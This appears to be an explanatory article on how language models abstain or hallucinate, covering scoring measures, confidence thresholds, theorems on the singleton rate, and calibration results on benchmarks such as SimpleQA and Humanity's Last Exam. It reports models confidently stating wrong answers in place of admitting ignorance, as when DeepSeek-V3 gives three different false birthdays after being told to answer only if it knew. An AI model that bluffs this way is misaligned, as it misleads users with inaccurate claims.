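# Abstention and admitting ignorance as AI models become more capable

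## What does it mean for a model to abstain, and how is it measured?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. When a user asks for a fact the model does not hold, it can say "I don't know" or produce a plausible guess. Researchers call admitting ignorance "abstention" and a confident falsehood a "hallucination". The evidence is mixed on whether models hallucinate less as they improve, even though a model that holds more facts needs to guess less often. Some studies find that larger models are better at judging which of their answers are right, while others find that several newer reasoning models invent more facts than their predecessors did. These findings differ partly because the studies counted different things.

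Developers train these models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and it picks up most of its facts there. Post-training turns that predictor into an assistant using example answers, human preferences or reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A reasoning model has had a lot of reinforcement learning and writes out a long chain of thought before it answers.

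A chain of thought clearly helps on some questions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, a chat model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The company's reasoning model, R1, spelled the word out and counted one. Working through the steps helps less when the question is someone's birthday, because the model has either stored the date or it hasn't.

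### Knowing, judging and admitting

In another test, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's date of birth and told it to respond only if it knew. Instead of abstaining, the model gave a different date in each of three attempts (3 July, 15 June and 1 January), all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. The disagreement among its answers was a usable sign that it didn't know.

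Knowledge is what a model gets right when it has to answer. Self-knowledge is the ability to tell which of its answers are probably right and which are probably wrong. Willingness to abstain is the tendency to decline when the chance of being right is low. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*, draw a similar line between self-knowledge and "self-expression", which is putting what the model holds faithfully into words. Psychologists who study metacognition have long distinguished monitoring one's knowledge from controlling what one does next (*Agentic Self-Awareness*, 2026). None of these distinctions requires a view on whether a model has an inner life. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) describes a test that uses only behaviour to score restraint, flat false assertion, and the match between confidence and accuracy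 separately.

Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how often they answer wrongly and how often they abstain. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. With no special instruction, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the other 63.2%, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong and declined only 2.6%. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess because only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%.

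So the two models could answer about equally many questions correctly, and most of the gap in the first run came from how readily they answered. The figures also suggest that GPT-5-mini could partly tell which questions it would get wrong. By declining, it gave up about a quarter of the correct answers it could produce when told to guess, but it avoided nearly three quarters of the errors. If it had declined questions at random, the two shares would have been about the same. The comparison is rough because changing the prompt can also change the answers.

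### What counts as declining

A model may decline to answer for reasons other than ignorance. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) sorts the grounds for abstention into whether the question has an answer, how confident the model is in its response, and whether answering would conflict with human values. A refusal to explain how to make a weapon falls under human values and is a separate subject from admitting ignorance, even when the two are worded similarly.

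Among questions that call for an admission of ignorance, some defeat everyone and others defeat only the model. Li and colleagues describe one set, SelfAware, with 3,369 questions, of which 31% have no settled answer because, for instance, scientists disagree or the matter is one of taste. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* instead uses questions with definite answers that are out of the model's reach, such as an event after its training data ends or a figure withheld from a document it was given. The right response to all of these is known in advance, so scoring is simple. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses two rates:

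- the abstention rate, which is the share of questions requiring abstention on which the model abstains;
- the over-abstention rate, which is the share of answerable questions on which it abstains.

Neither is of much use without the other, since a model that declined everything would score a perfect 100% on the abstention rate.

An ordinary factual question that one model should decline may be one that another model should answer. Most benchmarks avoid this problem by grading each response and leaving the model to judge its own limits. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, in which a second language model marks each response correct, incorrect or not attempted. The benchmark includes only questions that were chosen to have a single undisputed answer and that earlier OpenAI models got wrong in at least one of four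 responses. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger test for the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 questions across 42 professional topics. It adds a grade for partly correct answers and tells the model beforehand that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly.

The line between a hedge and an abstention is less clear than the grades suggest. SimpleQA counts a response as incorrect if it names the right footballer and then adds a wrong one, "but I am not totally sure". AA-Omniscience counts a response as not attempted if it says it does not know who first proposed a thought experiment and then offers two names, one of them right. SimpleQA's grader would probably mark that second response incorrect, because its rules treat a hedged contradiction as a contradiction. Such cases are a minority in tests with one-line answers, but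 they are one reason not to compare figures across benchmarks.

### Five measures from the same counts

Suppose a model is asked *n* questions. It gets *c* right and *w* wrong, gives *m* partly correct answers and declines *d*. All the common measures are calculated from these counts. The table applies them to three invented models that are each asked 100 questions and, for simplicity, give no partly correct answers.

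| Measure | Formula | Model A: 60 right, 36 wrong, 4 declined | Model B: 40 right, 30 wrong, 30 declined | Model C: 15 right, 20 wrong, 65 declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *c* / *n* | 60% | 40% | 15% |
| Error rate | *w* / *n* | 36% | 30% | 20% |
| Correct when attempted | *c* / (*c* + *w*) | 62.5% | 57.1% | 42.9% |
| Hallucination rate | *w* / (*w* + *m* + *d*) | 90% | 50% | 23.5% |
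| Net score | 100 × (*c* − *w*) / *n* | 24 | 10 | −5 |

Model A ranks first on accuracy, correct when attempted and net score. The order reverses on error rate and hallucination rate, where Model C ranks first and Model A last. The gap between the models also differs between these two measures. Model A's error rate is less than twice Model C's, but its hallucination rate is nearly four times as high.

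The error rate measures how often a model tells a user something false. The hallucination rate, as Jackson and colleagues define it, covers only the questions the model failed to answer correctly. It is the share of those on which the model asserted something false instead of declining or giving a partial answer. Model A failed on 40 questions and admitted it on four.

Sources use "hallucination rate" for different measures. OpenAI's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, often use it for the error rate, as do Kalai and colleagues in Nature. Model A's hallucination rate would be 36% by that definition and 90% by Artificial Analysis's. From here on, "hallucination rate" means the Artificial Analysis measure, and "error rate" means wrong answers out of all questions. Jackson and colleagues called the net score the Omniscience Index, but it is called the Net Score in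 the current version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The choice of measure also affects which real models rank first. In October 2026, three different models led that benchmark on net score, accuracy and hallucination rate.

Each of these measures, used alone, rewards some behaviour that nobody wants. Accuracy gives no credit for abstaining. A model that never answered would have an error rate and a hallucination rate of zero. Its net score would also be zero, which is better than Model C's, and Jackson and colleagues concede that it would have ranked fourth of the 36 models they tested. No model they tested came close to this, as even the most reticent attempted 42% of the questions.

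Wei and colleagues combined accuracy and correct when attempted into an F-score, their harmonic mean, but pointed out that it can reward guessing. With no partly correct answers, the F-score equals 2*c* divided by the total number of questions plus the number attempted, where *c* is the number of correct answers. One more attempt adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, twice the chance of being right to the numerator, so guessing raises the expected score whenever that chance exceeds half the current F-score. A model with an F-score of 30% gains on average from any guess with better than a 15% chance of being right. This threshold is lower for weaker models, so the F-score encourages them to guess more.

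### How a model can improve and get worse at once

Suppose the old version of a model gets 30 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong, and declines 30, while the new version gets 60 right and 30 wrong, and declines 10. Accuracy has doubled, the error rate has fallen from 40% to 30%, and the net score has risen from −10 to 30. But the hallucination rate has risen from 57% (40 of the 70 questions the old version didn't get right) to 75% (30 of 40). It would be correct to report that the new version hallucinates less, based on the error rate, or more, based on the hallucination rate.

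The rise in the hallucination rate does not establish that the new version bluffs where the old one would have declined. Suppose the 30 newly correct answers come from 20 questions that the old version declined and 10 that it got wrong. On the 40 questions that neither version can answer, both give 30 wrong answers and decline 10. The hallucination rate still rises by 18 points, because the 20 questions that the old version declined and the new one answers correctly have dropped out of the count.

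When a model correctly answers a question it previously declined, its hallucination rate rises as long as it still makes some errors, because fewer questions lack a correct answer but the number of wrong answers stays the same. When it corrects a wrong answer, the rate falls, unless the model never declines. The trend therefore depends partly on whether newly correct answers replace declined or wrong ones, which the totals don't show. Finding out whether a newer model has become more likely to bluff would require comparing the two versions' responses to each question that both fail to answer correctly.

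### When a guess is worth making

The net score treats a wrong answer as exactly as bad as a right answer is good. That is a choice, and for many uses it is the wrong one. Kalai and colleagues observe in Nature that an invented expansion of an acronym does less damage than a false figure for the capacity of an elevator. The general version lets the cost vary. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *L* points. If the chance of being right is *p*, then answering earns on average

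*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *L* = *p*(1 + *L*) − *L*.

This beats the zero for declining only when *p* is greater than *L* / (1 + *L*), the confidence threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits the principle to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a recognition system should reject an input rather than classify it. The next table gives the threshold for four penalties, the expected score at each for an answer with an 80% chance of being right, and the total scores of the three invented models.

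| Cost of a wrong answer (*L*) | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Average value of an 80% answer | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.8 | 60 | 40 | 15 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 | 24 | 10 | −5 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.2 | −48 | −50 | −45 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 | −264 | −230 | −165 |

The row for *L* = 0 is plain accuracy, under which a guess with any chance of being right raises the expected score. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks work this way and so reward guessing. The row for *L* = 1 is the net score. At *L* = 3 the order of the models changes, and all three would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

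Other papers write the same rule on different scales. Kalai and colleagues in Nature give a wrong answer 0, a right one 1 and an abstention *t* points, where *t* is the threshold. Subtracting *t* from every score and dividing by 1 − *t* turns this into the version above, so giving 0.75 points for an abstention is equivalent to deducting 3 for an error. (Their 2025 preprint mistakenly gives that penalty as 2, which contradicts its own formula.) *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives a right answer 1 − *t* and a wrong one −*t*, which are 0.15 and −0.85 at a threshold of 0.85. The same decision maximises the score in every version.

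The threshold applies to each question separately, so a model scores better if it can identify which of its answers are likely to be right. Model A was right on 62.5% of its attempts, which is too low to justify answering at *L* = 3. But suppose that 50 of its 96 answers each had a 90% chance of being right, yielding 45 right and 5 wrong, and that the other 46 were much less likely to be right, yielding 15 right and 31 wrong. If the model could distinguish the two groups and abstained on the second, its score at *L* = 3 would rise from −48 to 30. Its hallucination rate would fall from 90% to 9%, but its accuracy would fall from 60% to 45%, so it would look worse on an ordinary leaderboard.

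### Whether the confidence can be trusted

All of this assumes that the model has a usable estimate of *p*. Wei and colleagues obtained an estimate in two ways. They asked the model to state its confidence as a percentage, and they asked it the same question 100 times and counted how often it gave its most frequent answer. Another method is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and use the probability the model gives to "yes".

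A model is calibrated if these figures match its success. Of the answers it gives with confidence *p*, a fraction *p* should be right, and this should hold for every value of *p*. To sum up how far a model falls short, Li and colleagues give a formula that sorts answers into buckets by confidence:

expected calibration error = sum over buckets of (share of answers in the bucket) × |accuracy in the bucket − average confidence in the bucket|.

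A model might give 100 answers, 60 with 90% confidence and 40 with 60% confidence. If 45 of the 60 are right (75%) and 24 of the 40 are right (60%), its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. The model is overconfident in its 90% answers and well calibrated in its 60% answers.

A model can be well calibrated without its confidence being useful for deciding when to abstain. If it gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Li and colleagues therefore test selective prediction separately, by measuring whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. A common measure of this is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The 60% model would score 0.5, the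 same as chance. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), reflects both calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. It would be 0.24 for this model and 0 for one that gave 100% confidence to every right answer and 0% to every wrong one.

A model can be calibrated without ever abstaining. In Nature, Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that answers every question wrongly but reports 0% confidence each time, so its calibration error is zero.

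Conversely, a model can decline many questions without judging whether it can answer them, as Moon's experiments show. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and stated the scoring rule in the prompt. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of declined questions from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the models more cautious, but it lowered the share by 0.8 points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. With the line, the share had little room to rise because it was already so high. The four large commercial models that Kalai and colleagues tested did decline more as the stated threshold rose, so Moon's result may not carry over to them. Still, a high abstention rate is weak evidence of self-knowledge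 until someone has checked which questions the model declined.

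## Why do language models make things up, and does scale remove the cause?

During pretraining, a model learns from text that people wrote, with no labels marking which statements are true. Kalai and colleagues proved in a 2025 preprint that even if this text contained no falsehoods, a model fitted closely to it should still be expected to make false statements. The proof covers any model trained to match a body of text, whatever its architecture. Real text contains falsehoods, which should raise the error rate further.

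Language models make false statements because pretraining aims for a model that produces each kind of statement about as often as people do, including statements missing from its corpus. A model that always abstained would make no false statements, and neither would one that only recited random passages from an error-free corpus.

### From writing statements to judging them

The proof uses the model as a judge of statements and shows that a bad judge must also write falsehoods. It has four steps.

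1. Divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. "I don't know" counts as valid.
2. Set a test. Half the statements come from the same source as the training text, so they are all valid. The other half are random errors, each with the same chance of 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors.
3. Look up the probability that the model gives each statement. Above 1/|E| the verdict is "valid", and otherwise it is "error". A statement above this cut-off is more likely to turn up in the model's own writing than among the random errors.
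4. Count the share of wrong verdicts, which is the misclassification rate. Tossing a coin would score 50%.

The result is

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V| / |E| − δ,

where the error rate is the share of the model's output that is false. The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of the source text that lies above the cut-off and the share of the model's output that does.

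A hypothetical example shows why this holds. Suppose the judge accepts 5% of the errors in the test and rejects 10% of the valid statements. The model gives each accepted error a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up at least 5% of what it writes. The rejected valid statements make up 10% of the source text, so about 10% of the model's output, give or take δ, also lies below the cut-off. Very little of that output can be valid, at most |V|/|E|, because there are only |V| valid statements and each one below the cut-off has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors, so the model writes errors at least 15% of the time, less δ and |V|/|E|. The factor of two arises because the judge's misclassification rate is the average over the two halves of the test, 7.5%, which is half of 15%.

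The correction |V|/|E|, the number of valid responses divided by the number of wrong ones, is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the true date and "I don't know", so the correction is about 0.5%. A true-or-false question has only one wrong answer, so the correction is so large that the bound no longer constrains the error rate. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions.

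The correction δ is small after ordinary pretraining, which penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each piece of training text. If the model put too little probability above the cut-off, multiplying all the probabilities there by one constant and rescaling the total to 1 would lower the penalty. Once training can no longer improve the model this way, δ is near zero. This is a weaker condition than calibration at every level of confidence, because δ compares two totals at a single cut-off. Post-training pursues other objectives and can make δ larger.

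The next table applies the bound to four invented models that answer a question about one person's birthday. In this example, the source text always gives the true date.

| What the model does | Misclassification rate | δ | Lower bound on the error rate | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the true date | 0% | 0 | none | 0% |
| Spreads its answers evenly over 365 dates | 50% | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
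| Always gives the same wrong date | 50.1% | 1 | none | 100% |
| Always says "I don't know" | 50% | 1 | none | 0% |

A model that has no information about the date and spreads its answers evenly over the possible dates is perfectly calibrated, but it is wrong almost every time. The bound does not constrain a model that always abstains, or one that always gives a wrong date, because their miscalibration, δ, is as large as it can be. The theorem therefore allows a model that never states a falsehood, but not one that also stays faithful to the distribution of its training text when that text contains facts the model had no chance to learn.

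### Birthdays and the singleton rate

The bound matters only where a model judges badly, and every model must judge badly on some facts. In a summary for OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues give the example of labelling millions of pet photographs. An algorithm can learn to label them "cat" or "dog", but no algorithm, however advanced, could learn to label them with the pet's birthday, because birthdays are essentially random. They call such facts arbitrary, and a model can know one only if it has seen it.

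Alan Turing devised a method, published by I. J. Good in 1953, that uses the facts in a corpus to estimate how much it lacks. The share of observations that occur exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. For example, if a birdwatcher treats each sighting in turn as the last, that sighting is of a new species exactly when the birdwatcher saw the species only once.

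Suppose a corpus states people's birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those statements are about people whose birthday appears only once. Kalai and colleagues call that share, 20%, the singleton rate. By Turing's reasoning, about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would be about people whose birthdays the corpus lacks. A calibrated model gives birthdays for such people about as often as the source does and guesses the right date one time in 365, so its error rate on birthdays should be at least about 20%.

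The exact theorem, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. For the 100 million birthdays, with δ at zero, the floor is 20 − 0.5 − 1.5, or 18%. The third term shrinks slowly, and with only 10,000 examples it would be about 90 points, which would leave no floor at all. Kalai and colleagues also give an algorithm that is perfectly calibrated and whose error rate in this example would be at most 20.1%, so the singleton rate is close to the best that a calibrated model can do.

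The singletons indicate how much the corpus left out. Models don't necessarily get the singletons themselves wrong, since a model may well have memorised a date it saw once. The 20% also assumes that people come up in questions in the same proportions as in the corpus, where famous people appear often, so a quiz about obscure people would produce more errors.

The idea comes from a theorem in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The theorem covers statements written without a prompt and leaves out "I don't know". Their example is a post about who ate what for lunch, where, when and why. If half of all such posts state something that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. The 2025 paper adds questions and abstention, and extends the argument to errors on things that do follow a pattern.

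### Capitals, publication titles and letter counts

A country's capital appears many times in any large corpus, so almost no capitals are singletons (facts that appear only once), and the floor on the error rate is close to zero. Kalai and colleagues note that large models rarely make mistakes on facts as common as Einstein's birthday.

Publication titles seem as arbitrary as birthdays because no rule generates them, but they appear repeatedly, since authors list their papers on their CVs and several indexes copy the entries. Kalai and Vempala conclude that invented references are not statistically necessary, though chatbots are notorious for them. When asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral thesis, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different wrong one. Kalai and Vempala think a likely cause is limited capacity, because a model's parameters have to store much besides bibliographies.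 If so, letting the model consult a database would help even if the database contained only the model's training text. It would not help with a birthday that the text never mentioned.

Letter counting follows a rule, so how often an example appears in the training data hardly matters. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" partly because it receives the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than letters. Kalai and colleagues treat this as a case of a poor model, one whose design or training keeps it from representing the rule. Their formula also covers this case. If even the best model in a family misclassifies statements at some rate, every model in that family must generate text with an error rate of at least about twice that, minus the usual corrections.

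They illustrate this with trigram models, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so a trigram model must continue both the same way. If it has to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

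### What tests of the prediction found

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the prediction on models small enough that they could control all the training data. They trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before, on sets of 10,000 film records. Each record listed an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. By changing how often records repeated, they varied the share that appeared only once from 0% to 100%. As that share rose, the share of false records in the models' output rose roughly in a straight line, from about 0% to about 50%.

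A rise half as large as predicted doesn't contradict the theorem, because the lower bound on the error rate is the singleton rate minus miscalibration, and miscalibration rose too. But the theorem is then only a loose guide to actual error rates. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied with the model's type and size and with the data, and they treat the bound as qualitative.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four older transformer models (two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2) on 10,000 invented biographies. Again, the models made fewer false statements when fewer biographies appeared only once. The theorem also implies that a model could make fewer errors by being less calibrated, and they tested this by showing the models some biographies several times. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut false statements by about 40% in the smaller T5 model, while its accuracy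 on direct questions stayed about the same as before the repetition. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased false statements, and only early repetition reduced them, by 8% to 10%. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper, so it isn't a wholly independent check of the theorem.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid false statements by giving up calibration. They measured what they call the innovation rate, the share of a model's output that does not appear in its training text. They proved that if valid statements are rare among all possible ones, and nothing distinguishes unseen valid statements from false ones, nearly any model that goes beyond its training text will state falsehoods. A model that spreads its probability over many unseen statements will mostly produce false ones, and a model that concentrates it on a few has no way to pick the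 true ones. This makes it less likely that a large enough corpus would solve the problem by itself, because the errors depend on how much of the model's output goes beyond that corpus.

Das and Srivastava also trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that the share of new sentences closely tracked the share that judges rejected. However, the judges only decided whether a sentence could be a review, not whether it was factually correct. None of these tests compares a current commercial model's singleton rate with its errors. Das and Srivastava note that developers rarely release their training data.

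### Whether hallucination is inevitable

The theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* concerns pretrained models, and the paper's introduction says it is a mistake to conclude from the title that hallucination can never be cured. The paper predicts that post-training will reduce errors on arbitrary facts but make models somewhat less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues show that hallucination is not inevitable with a simple example of a system that would never state a falsehood. It connects a database of questions and answers to a calculator, so that it can give the chemical symbol for gold, work out 3 + 8 and say "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would be badly calibrated in the theorem's sense and not much use for conversation.

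*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues on different grounds that hallucination is inevitable. It uses diagonalisation, a method from Georg Cantor's work on infinite sets. The proof numbers all possible models and all possible questions, then defines the truth so that it differs from the first model's answer to the first question, the second model's answer to the second question, and so on. Every model is then wrong about something, whatever its architecture or training. Few people would dispute that no model can be right about everything, but the proof doesn't show how often a model will be wrong on the questions people ask, and it relies on a truth constructed to make the listed models wrong.

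When a model can abstain, the question is whether it must hide its ignorance, rather than whether it must be ignorant of some things. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) describes a trade-off in the theory of computation. A system that may answer "undetermined" can avoid false answers, but it has to give up some of the questions it could otherwise guarantee to answer. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work showing a similar trade-off for generated text, where, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text either produces some invalid statements or fails to produce the full range of valid ones.

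So the theorems leave developers to choose how much a model should try to answer. They don't explain why assistants still bluff after post-training, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining.

### What more data and parameters can remove

Scale does remove errors on things that follow a pattern. Kalai and colleagues point out that large models rarely misspell words or leave brackets unmatched, because spelling and brackets follow consistent patterns. Models got better at counting letters through the training that produced reasoning models such as R1, not just through size.

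More parameters should also help with facts that appear repeatedly in the training data but don't fit in a small model. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) treats a model as a compressed record of which statements are facts. When memory is limited, even the best compression gives some false statements the same high confidence as true ones. Experiments with very small networks, including one with 15,145 parameters, showed the same pattern qualitatively, and the networks accepted many more falsehoods when trained to put more weight on recognising facts. If language models behave the same way, invented references should become rarer as models grow.

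Adding parameters doesn't lower the singleton floor, however, because the theorem holds for any learning algorithm, whatever the model's size. More data does lower the floor, but slowly. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections a constant fraction of the entities appears exactly once, even as the collection grows. Suppose that each tenfold increase in text brings about 6.3 times as many different people, and that the fraction of them who appear once stays the same. The singleton rate for birthdays would then fall from 20% to about 13% with ten times the text and to 8% with a hundred times. More text also can't supply dates that nobody wrote down, and developers remove duplicates from their training text, which turns some repeated facts into singletons.

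Some errors don't come from missing facts. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) described one of two similar scientists, added a detail that ruled out one of them, and asked models which scientist fitted. Across 2,925 questions and eight model settings, with web search switched off, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. Many of the errors came from models that answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. Hu and colleagues attribute them to associations common enough in the training text to outweigh the detail in the question. They wrote the questions to provoke this mistake, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. But more text of the same kind would preserve the imbalance, which the singleton rate doesn't measure.

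If the training text lacks an arbitrary fact, a model without outside sources can avoid error about it only by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that this doesn't require a large model. Asked a question in Māori, a small model that knows no Māori can say so, while a model that knows some has to work out how confident it is. By that argument, scale can make it harder for a model to judge what it knows in some areas, since a larger model also has more subjects that it only partly knows.

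## Do larger models know better what they know?

Early evidence that self-knowledge grows with size comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from Anthropic, the company behind Claude. It tested models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, nearly always before any post-training. The tests checked whether a model's probabilities matched how often it was right on multiple-choice questions, whether it could judge its own answers, and whether it could learn to predict which questions it would get right. Larger models did better on most measures.

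### Three tests from 2022

In the multiple-choice test, Kadavath and colleagues measured the probability that the model gave to each option's letter. On BIG Bench, a large public collection of tasks, larger models had lower calibration error, and including a few solved examples in the prompt reduced it further. Rising accuracy doesn't obviously explain this, because they found no noticeable correlation between accuracy on a task and calibration on it.

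The result depended on the format. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" sharply reduced both accuracy and calibration, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Choosing it requires the model to reject every specific answer offered, which is different from admitting ignorance.

For the second test, the model answered an open question and then had to label its own answer true or false. The questions covered trivia, arithmetic, story completion, school maths problems and programming. Without examples in the prompt, the model's probability for "true" stayed close to 50% whatever the answer. With 20 examples it became fairly well calibrated, and on short answers its calibration improved further when it could compare five of its own attempts. Answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. This gap was wider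 in larger models, so Kadavath and colleagues suggested that models get better at checking answers faster than they get better at producing them.

Larger models were better at judging their own answers, even though their task was harder: models of every size found it easier to sort right from wrong among a smaller model's answers. On programming, the Brier score for self-evaluation didn't improve with size, because the small models' programs nearly always failed, which made the outcome easy to predict.

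In the third test, before proposing an answer, models predicted whether they could answer a question correctly. The researchers had each model attempt every trivia question 30 times, then trained it to predict the share of attempts it got right, which they called P(IK), for "I know". The 52-billion-parameter model learned to predict this well on new trivia questions. The next table gives its AUROC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) on other kinds of question, first after training on trivia alone and then after training on everything except the school maths problems.

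| Kind of question | Trained on trivia only | Trained on all but school maths |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School maths problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Training on trivia taught the model something about its limits on other tasks, and this transfer improved with model size. Transfer was weak for story completion, where the model almost always predicted that it would fail. On arithmetic, the model ranked questions well by its chance of answering them correctly, but the probabilities it gave were inaccurate. Adding arithmetic to the training improved the Brier score from 0.194 to 0.042. On school maths problems, which were in neither training set, the model was mostly underconfident after training on trivia alone and overconfident after broader training.

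A model could score well on this test by learning which questions are hard for everyone, without learning anything about itself. To check for this, Kadavath and colleagues took two 12-billion-parameter models with different pretraining text and looked at trivia questions that only one of them got right. On average, the first model gave a 46.3% probability that it knew the answer to questions only it got right, against 40.8% for questions only the other model got right. The second model gave 47.7% and 40.9%. Each model's predictions therefore reflected its own knowledge, but the difference was only about 6 points.

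The largest model's estimate of its chance of knowing an answer also changed with information in the prompt. Asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model gave an estimate of 18%. The estimate rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question, although the researchers had trained the model only on questions without added context.

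### What post-training does to calibration

Kadavath and colleagues also ran a quick check on a version of their models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses people prefer. Its probabilities looked badly calibrated. The researchers expected this because such training tends to concentrate probability on the responses that earn the most reward.

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) described the same problem in a much larger model. The pretrained GPT-4 was well calibrated on a set of multiple-choice exam questions, but post-training made its calibration noticeably worse.

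Dividing the Anthropic models' raw scores by 2.5 before turning them into probabilities, a method called temperature scaling, largely restored their calibration on three tests. For example, it changes probabilities of 95% and 5% for two options to 76% and 24%. In a two-way choice, the adjustment can't change how answers rank by confidence, so the feedback training had mostly exaggerated the models' probabilities without destroying the information in them. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that a single adjustment can't undo, and later reasoning models have had far more of it.

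Both results concern the probabilities a model internally assigns to its answers, which most users never see. The tests of current models mostly ask the model to state a percentage instead.

### Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

The longest series of such figures for leading models comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and nearly 1,000 contributors, describes a prompt that asks for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. The calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers, so large gaps count for more than in the expected calibration error. Scale AI's leaderboard ranks models by accuracy but also lists their calibration error.

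Figures for the older models, up to GPT-5, come from the January 2026 paper. The encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces the leaderboard's May 2026 figures, and an earlier version reproduces those from February.

| Model | Date of figures | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | January 2026 | 2.7% | 89 | 92% |
| o1 | January 2026 | 8.0% | 83 | 91% |
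| GPT-5 | January 2026 | 25.3% | 50 | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | May 2026 | 44.3% | 38 | 82% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | January 2026 | 4.6% | 88 | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2026 | 21.6% | 72 | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | May 2026 | 46.4% | 51 | 97% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | January 2026 | 4.1% | 84 | 88% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | January 2026 | 7.8% | 75 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 34.4% | 46 | 80% |
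| Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | 36.2% | 47 | 83% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | February 2026 | 5.7% | 83 | 89% |
| Muse Spark | May 2026 | 40.6% | 50 | 91% |

Calibration error fell by 30 to 50 points in every company's line. This drop alone doesn't show a large gain in self-knowledge, because the error would also fall if a model kept claiming to be 90% sure and got more questions right. That model's error would be 80 points at 10% accuracy and 50 points at 40% accuracy.

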